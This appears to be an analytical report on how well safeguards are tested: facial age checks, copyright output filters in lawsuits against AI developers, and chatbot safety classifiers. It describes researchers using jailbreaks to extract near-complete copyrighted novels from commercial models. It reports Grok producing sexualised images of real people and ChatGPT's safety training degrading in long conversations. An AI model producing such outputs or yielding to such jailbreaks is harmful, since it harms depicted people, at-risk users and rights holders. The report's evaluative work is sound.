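The good results in the first rows depend on the seven-year margin. Idemia's algorithm stopped 98 per cent of 17-year-olds, but also 97 per cent of 18-year-olds. The last column gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so stopping everyone aged 18 to 24 would produce roughly the same 14 per cent. At this setting, facial estimation spares older adults a document check but does little for young adults.

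An algorithm's average error in estimating age is also a poor guide to how well it enforces an age limit. Yoti's and Neurotechnology's algorithms had almost the same average error, but Neurotechnology's passed two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using the average error to judge age verification.

The software made far more errors for some groups than for others. One of Innovatrics' algorithms judged 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls from East Africa to be 25 or over, but none of the 17-year-old boys from Eastern Europe. Poorer photographs also increased errors. Yoti's average error rose from 3.3 years on immigration office pictures to 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border. NIST did not test disguises, make-up or other attempts to fool the software.

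Newer algorithms still pass some minors. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the lowest rate of minors passed under Challenge 25 was 1.7 per cent, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Age limits in the mid-teens are harder to enforce. In NIST's October 2024 results, a Yoti algorithm had the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, 1.88 years. Its true-positive rate, presumably the share it placed in the correct age band, was still only 57 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

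### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The 2023 Texas law applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors must prove their age with an official identity document or "transactional data", such as employment or mortgage records. The law does not list facial age estimation as a method. Sites that break the law face fines of up to $10,000 a day (Easley, *Screening Speech*, 2026).

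The trial judge, David Ezra, blocked the age-check requirement. He applied strict scrutiny, the standard from *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, and held that Texas had "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, as Tech Policy Press quotes him. Filters were the main alternative. An appeals court sided with Texas, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in June 2025.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under this standard, a state does not have to choose the least restrictive method. Unlike the government in *Ashcroft*, Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well than its law, so the Court could uphold the law without deciding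 which worked better.

He also needed little evidence that age checks keep minors out, and he cited no measurement of how often they do. He relied on the long use of age checks in ordinary commerce and wrote, as quoted by SCOTUSblog, that the law required "established verification methods already in use by pornographic sites and other industries".

Thomas's comparison with shops is partly persuasive. States require identification for alcohol without first measuring how many teenagers this stops, and few people think the rule is pointless. But a teenager blocked by one website can open another in seconds, which is easier than finding another shop.

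Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content. She stressed the privacy risk to adults who must reveal their identity to view lawful material (The 19th, 2025). She argued that Texas should not be able to restrict adults' access "if that is not in fact necessary" (Ballotpedia, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*).

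Kagan thought the law might well survive strict scrutiny, but Texas would have had to prove that no less restrictive measure would protect children as well. A proper comparison of age checks and filters would have needed figures for how much exposure each prevents, given that some sites ignore the law and some parents don't install filters.

### What the Australian trial tested

Australia's parliament passed its social media ban in November 2024, before the government's Age Assurance Technology Trial had produced any results. The trial's final report, published in 2025, covered 48 providers. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025), by the Age Check Certification Scheme, lists among its main findings that age checks can work "privately, efficiently and effectively" and that the company had "independently validated" providers' claims. The same report says the trial was intended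 to test whether the technologies worked as a whole, not whether every product worked as claimed. It made no policy recommendations.

On average, document checks gave the right result for about 97 per cent of the adult and teenage "mystery shoppers" who tried them, but several providers could not tell whether a document had been reported lost or stolen.

The results for faces were much weaker. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives combined figures for six providers at 16, the age limit that mattered for the ban.

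| True age | Tests | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed, even though the company had left out two providers for "consistent poor performance". If the systems had overestimated and underestimated ages equally often, fewer than half of 15-year-olds would have passed, so the systems must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages.

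Parts of the company's commentary contradict its own data. It wrote that a limit of 13 reliably keeps out children of 11 and 12, but in its tests 47 per cent of 11-year-olds and 63 per cent of 12-year-olds passed. It gave the share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused at the limit of 16 as 8.5 per cent in the text and 13.9 per cent in the table. It wanted at least 95 per cent of eligible users to pass, yet concluded that sites should set their threshold at 19 or above, which would keep out more children but also refuse more eligible 16- and 17-year-olds.

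The company's main defence was that nobody should expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age. It recommended a buffer zone, with a second check for users close to the limit. This is sound advice for a limit of 18, since most adults have documents. But by the company's figures, the buffer for a limit of 16 would run from about 12 or 13 to 19 or 20, so almost every teenager would need the second check. The company acknowledged that limited access to official records makes it hard to verify children's exact ages.

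Critics made mistakes too. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, wrote that a recommended system would treat over 40 per cent of ten-year-olds as over 16. That figure appears to come from the test with a threshold of 13, which 45 per cent of ten-year-olds passed. The chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia had resigned from the advisory board in August 2025 over the trial's preliminary report and press release.

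Ministers used the trial's headline findings. The Australian Government announced that the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians" from explicit and unsuitable content. The trial had measured whether systems judged ages correctly, not what children saw. Anika Wells, the communications minister, called it the latest evidence that platforms had access to technology to protect young people better. This was fairer but left out how often facial age estimation passed 14- and 15-year-olds.

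### The ban in its first year

Australia's social media ban took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, but sets no maximum error rate for age checks. Children may still watch videos or read posts without an account.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Surveys are a better guide to compliance, because one child can hold several accounts and the count leaves out accounts the platforms missed.

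| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Regulator, 898 parents, January–February 2026 | About 7 in 10 children who had used Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had an account |
| Regulator, 803 children aged 10–15, March–April 2026 | 42.1% had an account, down from 52.4% before the ban; 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks |
| Pureprofile, a market research company, June 2026 | 78% of under-16s still used the platforms |

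SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported the first survey, and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* gives the details of the second. The fall in accounts amounts to about one account holder in five, which the regulator, eSafety, called modest but statistically significant. There was no comparison group, so some of the change could have other causes, such as the time of year.

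Errors in facial estimation explain only part of children's continued use of the platforms. Only 31 per cent of the children in Pureprofile's survey had had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). So about 15 per cent of all the children said they had passed a scan, far fewer than the 78 per cent still using the platforms. Most of those users had presumably kept an account without a face scan, opened an account by other means or used the platforms without one.

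Some platforms also weakened their age checks by letting children repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March. If a child has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance to 49 per cent. Attempts with the same face are not fully independent, but estimates vary from picture to picture. Hanaoka and colleagues tested algorithms on 1,991 photographs that an artist had taken of himself over the years, and even the steadiest algorithms' errors varied by about two years. In a one-minute video, talking, smiling and frowning also changed the estimates.

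The regulator moved towards enforcement against five platforms, but it acknowledged in eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that it had to prove a platform had not taken reasonable steps, and that showing some children still had accounts would not be enough. The government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). On that view, a law can be worthwhile even if many teenagers get round it, but the government would still need to show that the ban reduces harm. The regulator is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, which should provide better evidence than a count of accounts.

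### Britain's criteria and the move to other sites

Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks on sites that allow pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out four criteria in January 2025:

- technical accuracy, meaning how well the method judges age in test conditions;
- robustness, meaning how well it works in real conditions, including when children use simple tricks to get round it;
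- reliability, meaning that it gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence;
- fairness, meaning that it avoids bias between groups of users.

Ofcom's criteria cover more than a vendor's average error, and one of them, robustness, directly addresses evasion. But Ofcom did not set a minimum score for any criterion. It accepted document matching and facial age estimation as capable of being highly effective, and rejected a user's own declaration of age.

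The duty took effect on 25 July 2025. According to Ofcom's 2025 *Online Nation* report, daily use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British user appear to be in another country, more than doubled to about 1.4 million people in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Those figures don't show how many users were children, and adults who did not want to upload a passport or a picture of their face also had a reason to use a VPN.

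American search data show a similar shift. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and colleagues, compared Google searches in states that had passed age-check laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51 per cent lower than expected. Searches for XVideos, the largest that did not comply, were 48 per cent higher, and those for VPNs were 24 per cent higher.

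The percentages do not cancel out because the sites started with different numbers of searches, so total viewing may still have fallen. Pornhub had responded to most of these laws by blocking the whole state, so much of its loss does not measure the accuracy of age checks. The search data also combine adults and children. In Australia, where surveys did ask children, Pureprofile found under-16s moving to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids, while *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

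## Output filters in copyright cases against AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In copyright suits against AI developers, judges have had to consider software meant to stop a chatbot from reproducing the books and songs in its training data. The large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT learn to write by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including millions of copyrighted books. American law allows some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use", which judges assess by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. A developer whose chatbot gave readers whole novels would have trouble with the last two factors, so it matters whether the safeguards prevent this.

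### How a model can hold a book that users never see

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which lawyers often confuse. A model has memorised a text if the text is stored in some form in its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, and by convention they require a match of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments), which is about 37 words. Even if a passage were so predictable that a model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. It would get five tokens right 59 per cent of the time, so a short match is weak evidence of memorisation.

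A model can contain most of a novel without any user seeing a page of it, because developers can use several safeguards to keep memorised text from reaching users. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests for long copyrighted passages. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, for instance by looking for long matches with protected works, much as earlier music filters did with recordings.

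Output filters are hard to judge from outside. If a tester asks a model for the text of a book and gets none of it, the filter may have worked, or the model may never have memorised the book. To find out which, someone has to run the same prompts with the filters off, and usually only the developer can do that.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, bought and scanned millions of others, and trained its models on a selection of them. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* that training on the books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

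Anthropic had asked Alsup to decide the question without a trial, so he had to accept the authors' version of any disputed facts. The authors said the models had memorised their books. Alsup took this "for granted" and wrote that each model could have recited the works if asked.

Alsup then explained that the memorised copies had gone no further because, in the public version of Claude, other software filtered users' requests and the model's answers. His source was three paragraphs in a report by Zhao, an expert the authors had hired. The order gives no error rate for the filters, no number of prompts and no description of any test.

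Since this evidence came from Anthropic's opponents, there is little reason to doubt that the filters existed. But Alsup also wrote that the software was there "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users", and he cited nothing that measured whether it did. Nor did he explain how the filters worked, though he mentioned that they might have used copies of books, presumably to compare with the model's answers.

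The authors had not alleged that Claude gave anyone a copy of their work, and Alsup relied on this in analysing three of the four factors. Under the first, it helped him answer the argument that the models had memorised the authors' creative expression. Under the third, it made the copying of entire books "especially reasonable". Under the fourth, it meant that Claude did not replace sales of the originals in a way that copyright law forbids. The second factor, the nature of the works, weighed against Anthropic.

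The authors' concession mattered more than the filters. A judge does not have to test something that neither side disputes, so Alsup would probably have reached the same result if Claude had had no filters, as long as the authors still alleged no copying in its answers. Whether or not the models had memorised the books, he also considered training on them highly "transformative", meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. His ruling against the pirated library did not depend on the filters.

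Alsup wrote that if users had received infringing text, the authors "would have a different case", and that they remained free to bring one. The order is therefore good authority on training when nobody alleges infringing output. It is weak evidence that Claude's filters worked, because Alsup's statement about them was not a finding of fact after a trial. The trial he ordered was to cover only the pirated library, and Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle those claims for $1.5 billion.

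### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a similar case in which both sides had tested the model. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had given the models extra training to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. The court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) summarises the experts' findings.

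Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama models repeat their training data, but no model produced more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens from the most susceptible model in 60 per cent of her tests, but she testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books in any meaningful way.

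Chhabria had much better evidence than Alsup. The experts had tested the books at issue, tried to defeat the safeguard, and broadly agreed on the result. Chhabria could also compare their result with Google Books, a search service that an appeals court had approved in 2015 even though users could see scattered snippets totalling up to 16 per cent of a book. Alsup had likened Claude's filters to Google's limits on snippets, but had no such figure for Claude.

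The opinion leaves out how many passages the experts tried and how they chose them, so the meaning of the 60 per cent figure is unclear. If the authors' expert had chosen passages at random, the figure would suggest that Llama had memorised more than half of the text, which is hard to reconcile with her testimony. She may have picked passages she expected Llama to have memorised.

The 50-token limit may also come from the test. In the standard method, researchers ask for exactly 50 tokens and check whether they match the original text. If the experts used that method, as the figures suggest, their results could not show whether Llama would have reproduced another page. Chhabria reasonably regarded 50 tokens as too little to replace a book, but researchers consider a match of that length strong evidence that the model has stored the passage.

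Because of the test results, Chhabria rejected the argument that readers could get the authors' books from Llama instead of buying them. He thought it more promising to argue that AI-written books would flood the market and reduce sales of books written by people, but the authors had offered almost no evidence of this. He wrote that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

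### Later measurements of Llama

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 models had memorised of each of 200 books. The developers publish the models' weights, so anyone can download and examine them. The paper's first version appeared in May 2025, after Chhabria's hearing and about a month before his ruling.

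The team took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. For *The Great Gatsby*, this produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in 1,000. As a check, they applied the method to books published after Meta had finished collecting Llama's training data. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places.

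The table compares two books in Llama 3.1 70B, a large model that Meta trained on both. One of them, *Sandman Slim*, is a novel by Kadrey, the first named plaintiff.

| Probability of an exact continuation | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*: share of book covered | *Sandman Slim*: share of book covered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% | 75.44% | 0.28% |
| At least 50% | 43.26% | 0.12% |

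Results for most of the plaintiffs' books were as low as for Kadrey's, which supports Chhabria's conclusion. But Chhabria had treated all the plaintiffs' books alike, and at least one was a clear exception. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the thirteen authors.

This does not show that someone could read Coates's book through Llama, because the test supplies the real text before each passage. A reader would need about half of the book to extract the other half. Cooper and colleagues reported regenerating only one book, *Harry Potter*, from beginning to end, starting with its first few words. They also tested versions of Llama without the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and Meta's measures against copying may not have covered those versions. But people can download such versions and run them without any filter.

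An average across many books can hide extensive memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could truthfully quote the 0.6 per cent figure as evidence that memorisation is rare. Memorisation also varies between model versions. At the 1 per cent threshold, the largest model in the first Llama series had memorised about 25 per cent of *Harry Potter*, compared with 91 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

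The study also found that most of the models had memorised very little of most books, which casts doubt on Alsup's assumption that a model could recite everything. He also assumed that the filters let nothing through, and neither assumption had been tested. If a model has memorised only a few books, its filters have much less to stop.

This variation may help explain why the Bartz authors did not bring a claim about Claude's answers. They wanted to represent large groups of copyright owners, which requires the members' claims to have a lot in common. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation claims are poorly suited to such cases because each book needs its own evidence.

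### Song lyrics in California and Munich

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement on this part of *Concord v. Anthropic*. The agreement required Anthropic to keep its existing "guardrails" against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers found the guardrails were failing, they could notify Anthropic, which had to investigate and explain in writing what it would do.

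Anthropic's agreement with the publishers set no maximum failure rate, whereas the 2001 order against Napster required a rate of zero. The agreement gave the publishers a role in finding mistakes, which is a practical way to improve a filter because they know their own songs and have a strong incentive to look for copies. But Anthropic's promise to keep the guardrails was not evidence of how well they worked, and the agreement did not require an independent test.

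A German court had examples of lyrics that users could obtain from ChatGPT. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known authors. It argued that ChatGPT had memorised the songs and reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that a model could repeat training material unintentionally. But it said that its models learned patterns instead of storing texts, and that the output depended on what the user typed, as *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart, reports.

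The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that simple prompts did not shift responsibility to the user (Thyagarajan, *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*). It also held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both by storing them in the model and by showing them to users. An exception for text and data mining covered copying to prepare the training data but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

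An output filter can't fix copying within the model, because the lyrics remain there even if no user sees them. Alsup had also assumed that the model in his case contained copies, but he held that making them in training was fair use. If other European courts follow the Munich ruling, developers will need to show what their models have memorised as well as what their filters block.

GEMA's examples were direct evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards failed for these songs, but they do not show how often the safeguards failed for others. The ruling is also not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary available in September 2026, listed an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

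### Tests of four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether safeguards on commercial models stopped people from extracting books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract eleven books still under copyright in the United States and two older ones from models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They gave each model a short opening passage and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards.

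The team measured success by "near-verbatim recall", the share of a book that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. Software looked for identical runs of words that appeared in the same order in the book and in the model's output. It joined runs separated by only a few words and discarded any resulting passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The researchers then divided the number of remaining matching words by the number of words in the book. A high figure here means that the safeguards failed, whereas high recall in a filter is desirable.

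The strict minimum length makes chance matches very unlikely, but the measure misses short passages and text that appears in the wrong order. As a check, the team tried to extract a novel published at the end of July 2025, too late for any of the models to have learned it, and failed.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost of generating the text |
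|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*. The 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. A more intensive version of the test extracted more from GPT-4.1, so the 4 per cent is a minimum.

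These were among the most striking results, but most of the experiments gave 10 per cent or less. The team chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, which made success more likely than with books picked at random. The first step failed with all four models for one of the thirteen books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies, because they used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run.

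The researchers told the companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### What the tests mean for the Bartz ruling

The results contradict any general claim that Anthropic's safeguards always kept users from receiving copyrighted books. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, four months before Alsup's order, and within three months of the order outsiders had obtained nearly all of two copyrighted novels from the model. A similar test during the case could have shown Alsup that the safeguards could fail.

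The study does not show that Claude ever reproduced a book by Bartz, Graeber or Johnson. The researchers tested none of these authors' books, and since models memorise most books only slightly, Claude may have memorised little of them. Alsup's narrower statement, that nobody had alleged or shown infringing copies of these authors' works, remains correct.

The researchers also used Claude through its programming interface for software developers. Alsup was describing the public Claude service, which may have had different filters. Outsiders also could not tell which safeguard had failed. The model may have stopped refusing while an output filter missed the text, or the interface may have had no output filter for books. Only Anthropic could have settled this, by running the same prompts through the interface and the public service with each safeguard switched on and off.

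Even proof that the filters had failed might not have changed Alsup's view of the market, because few people would pay about $120 and use a jailbreak to get an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy for much less. Cooper and colleagues similarly note, in discussing Llama, that there are easier ways to pirate a book. They also argue that a developer bears more responsibility when a simple request produces the text than when someone works hard to defeat the safeguards. By that reasoning, the results for Gemini and Grok are more troubling than the higher figure for Claude.

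### A disputed figure from 2026

Poorly tested claims can also favour the plaintiffs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes experiments with 81 books on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers trained the models further on other books, then asked them to write passages based on plot summaries. In the best cases, they reported recovering 85 to 90 per cent of a book.

Cooper published a detailed criticism of the paper in September 2026, after current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing it in court. The headline figure counts any match of five or more words, far below the usual minimum of about 37. The researchers also generated 100 answers for each excerpt, roughly 100 times as much text as the book contained, and counted a word as recovered if it appeared in a matching phrase in any answer. With that much text, many ordinary phrases will match by chance.

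The plot summaries sometimes contained exact phrases from the book. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more between the summary and the answer, but Cooper argues that the summaries could still have given away some of the text. The paper also had no control test on books that the models could not have memorised, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 85 to 90 per cent came from chance or from the prompts.

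Cooper co-wrote both of the extraction studies described earlier and worked until December 2025 for Microsoft, a defendant in similar lawsuits, so Cooper is not neutral. But readers do not need to trust Cooper to see the main objection, that five words are too few to prove copying. Cooper also accepts that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains real evidence of memorisation. For some books, the models reproduced unbroken passages of several hundred words. Those passages could support a claim that a model had memorised parts of a particular book, but not that it had memorised nearly all of it.

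## AI safety classifiers and refusals before regulators and legislators, 2023 to 2026

AI developers also use safeguards to stop their models from helping with weapons, hacking, self-harm or sexual abuse. These include refusal systems, which combine refusal training with written instructions to the model, and safety classifiers, which are AI models that filter inputs and outputs. Since 2023, developers have described both to legislators and regulators, often without giving error rates.

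On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. Two months earlier OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. That result came from OpenAI's own test and compared two OpenAI models, so it could not support a claim about competitors. The 82 per cent figure also does not show how many harmful requests still succeeded. GPT-4 would have answered 9 per cent of the test requests if GPT-3.5 had answered half of them, or less than 2 per cent if GPT-3.5 had answered a tenth.

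### Long conversations and laws for minors

OpenAI published a more candid account of its safeguards on 26 August 2025, in the blog post *Helping people when they need it most*. The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI wrote that it trained its models to direct suicidal users to professional help. But it acknowledged that the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might recommend a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

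In the post, the company admitted that this happened but did not say how often or after how many messages. The admission still matters for any figure based on single messages. If a model responds properly to 99 per cent of risky messages and its reliability never declines, the chance of at least one bad answer in a conversation with 100 such messages is 63 per cent. Any decline over the conversation would raise that chance.

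California's legislature was then finishing two bills on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one of them, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish details of it. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like Facebook's proactive rate, that number will leave out the misses, which here are users in danger whom a chatbot failed to refer.

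Newsom vetoed the other bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and certain other dangers. He thought it might in effect ban children from using such products. After OpenAI's admission, it is hard to see how a developer could have shown that its chatbot met this standard. California thus chose a law that companies could comply with by having a protocol, and rejected one that perhaps no existing safeguard could have satisfied. A middle option would have been to set a maximum failure rate, measured over conversations of realistic length.

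### What governments accepted about Grok

The clearest reliance on a developer's assurance came in January 2026 and involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample of Grok's images, so "at least" is too strong.

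Indonesia blocked Grok first, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on the network. It also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, without naming them.

Malaysia's communications regulator met representatives of X a week later, and restored access to Grok on 23 January. In a statement quoted in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator said it did so because "X has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented". It had taken into account the company's "explanations and initial confirmation", and promised to keep monitoring the service. The regulator did not specify the measures or mention a test in the statement.

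Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February after X submitted a written commitment. In the letter, X described several layers of measures it had already put in place, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Alexander Sabar, a senior official, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that the Philippines also lifted a block after X agreed to safety measures.

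There is a case for restoring access, since blocking a whole chatbot also stops its lawful uses and all three governments could block it again. But they could first have asked a few officials to try the service, which would have taken an afternoon.

British and European regulators pursued investigations of X despite its announcement. Ofcom (2026) had opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later it called the measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and opened its own investigation on 26 January.

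### What Reuters tested

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes a test of the chatbot's new limits by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The results are in the Irish Examiner's longer version of the report, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

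| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time.

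The second batch of requests came between Malaysia's decision and Indonesia's. The drop from 82 to 67 per cent might reflect an improvement, but with so few requests, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed the system between the two batches.

Even the lower rate may overstate how well the safeguard worked. Grok failed to produce the images 24 times, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it gave no answer, showed a general error message or produced pictures of different people. Some of these may have been faults rather than refusals.

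The results are consistent with some of what X had said. Its main promise concerned public posts, and the reporters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in such large numbers. They got their images from the chatbot, which that promise did not clearly cover. They also worked from countries that had not blocked Grok, so their test does not show what a user in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta could obtain. But Malaysia's regulator had described the measures as applying to "the Grok application", without limiting them to public posts, and an official who had read X's announcement closely would have had reason to ask about private use.

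The test does not show that the rival chatbots had the right settings either, because a chatbot that refused to edit any photograph of a person would also have declined every request. To measure overblocking, the reporters would have needed to request harmless edits as well, such as changing the colour of a coat.

Other evidence is less precise. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's mid-January finding that most of the Grok users' content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. The analysis covered what people made with Grok, not how often Grok refused. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit AI-generated pictures. Some of those could have been made before the new limits, in which case leaving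 them online would be a failure of a different safeguard.

### What Ofcom could check

Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Ofcom had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still see some of the pornography behind X's age gates. Ofcom would not have found this fault if it had closed the case in January. The fault appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

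The regulator then set aside its questions about X's duties to children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months, it had not reached even a provisional decision about illegal content. Gathering evidence properly is slow, and a safeguard on an AI model may change several times before the investigation ends.

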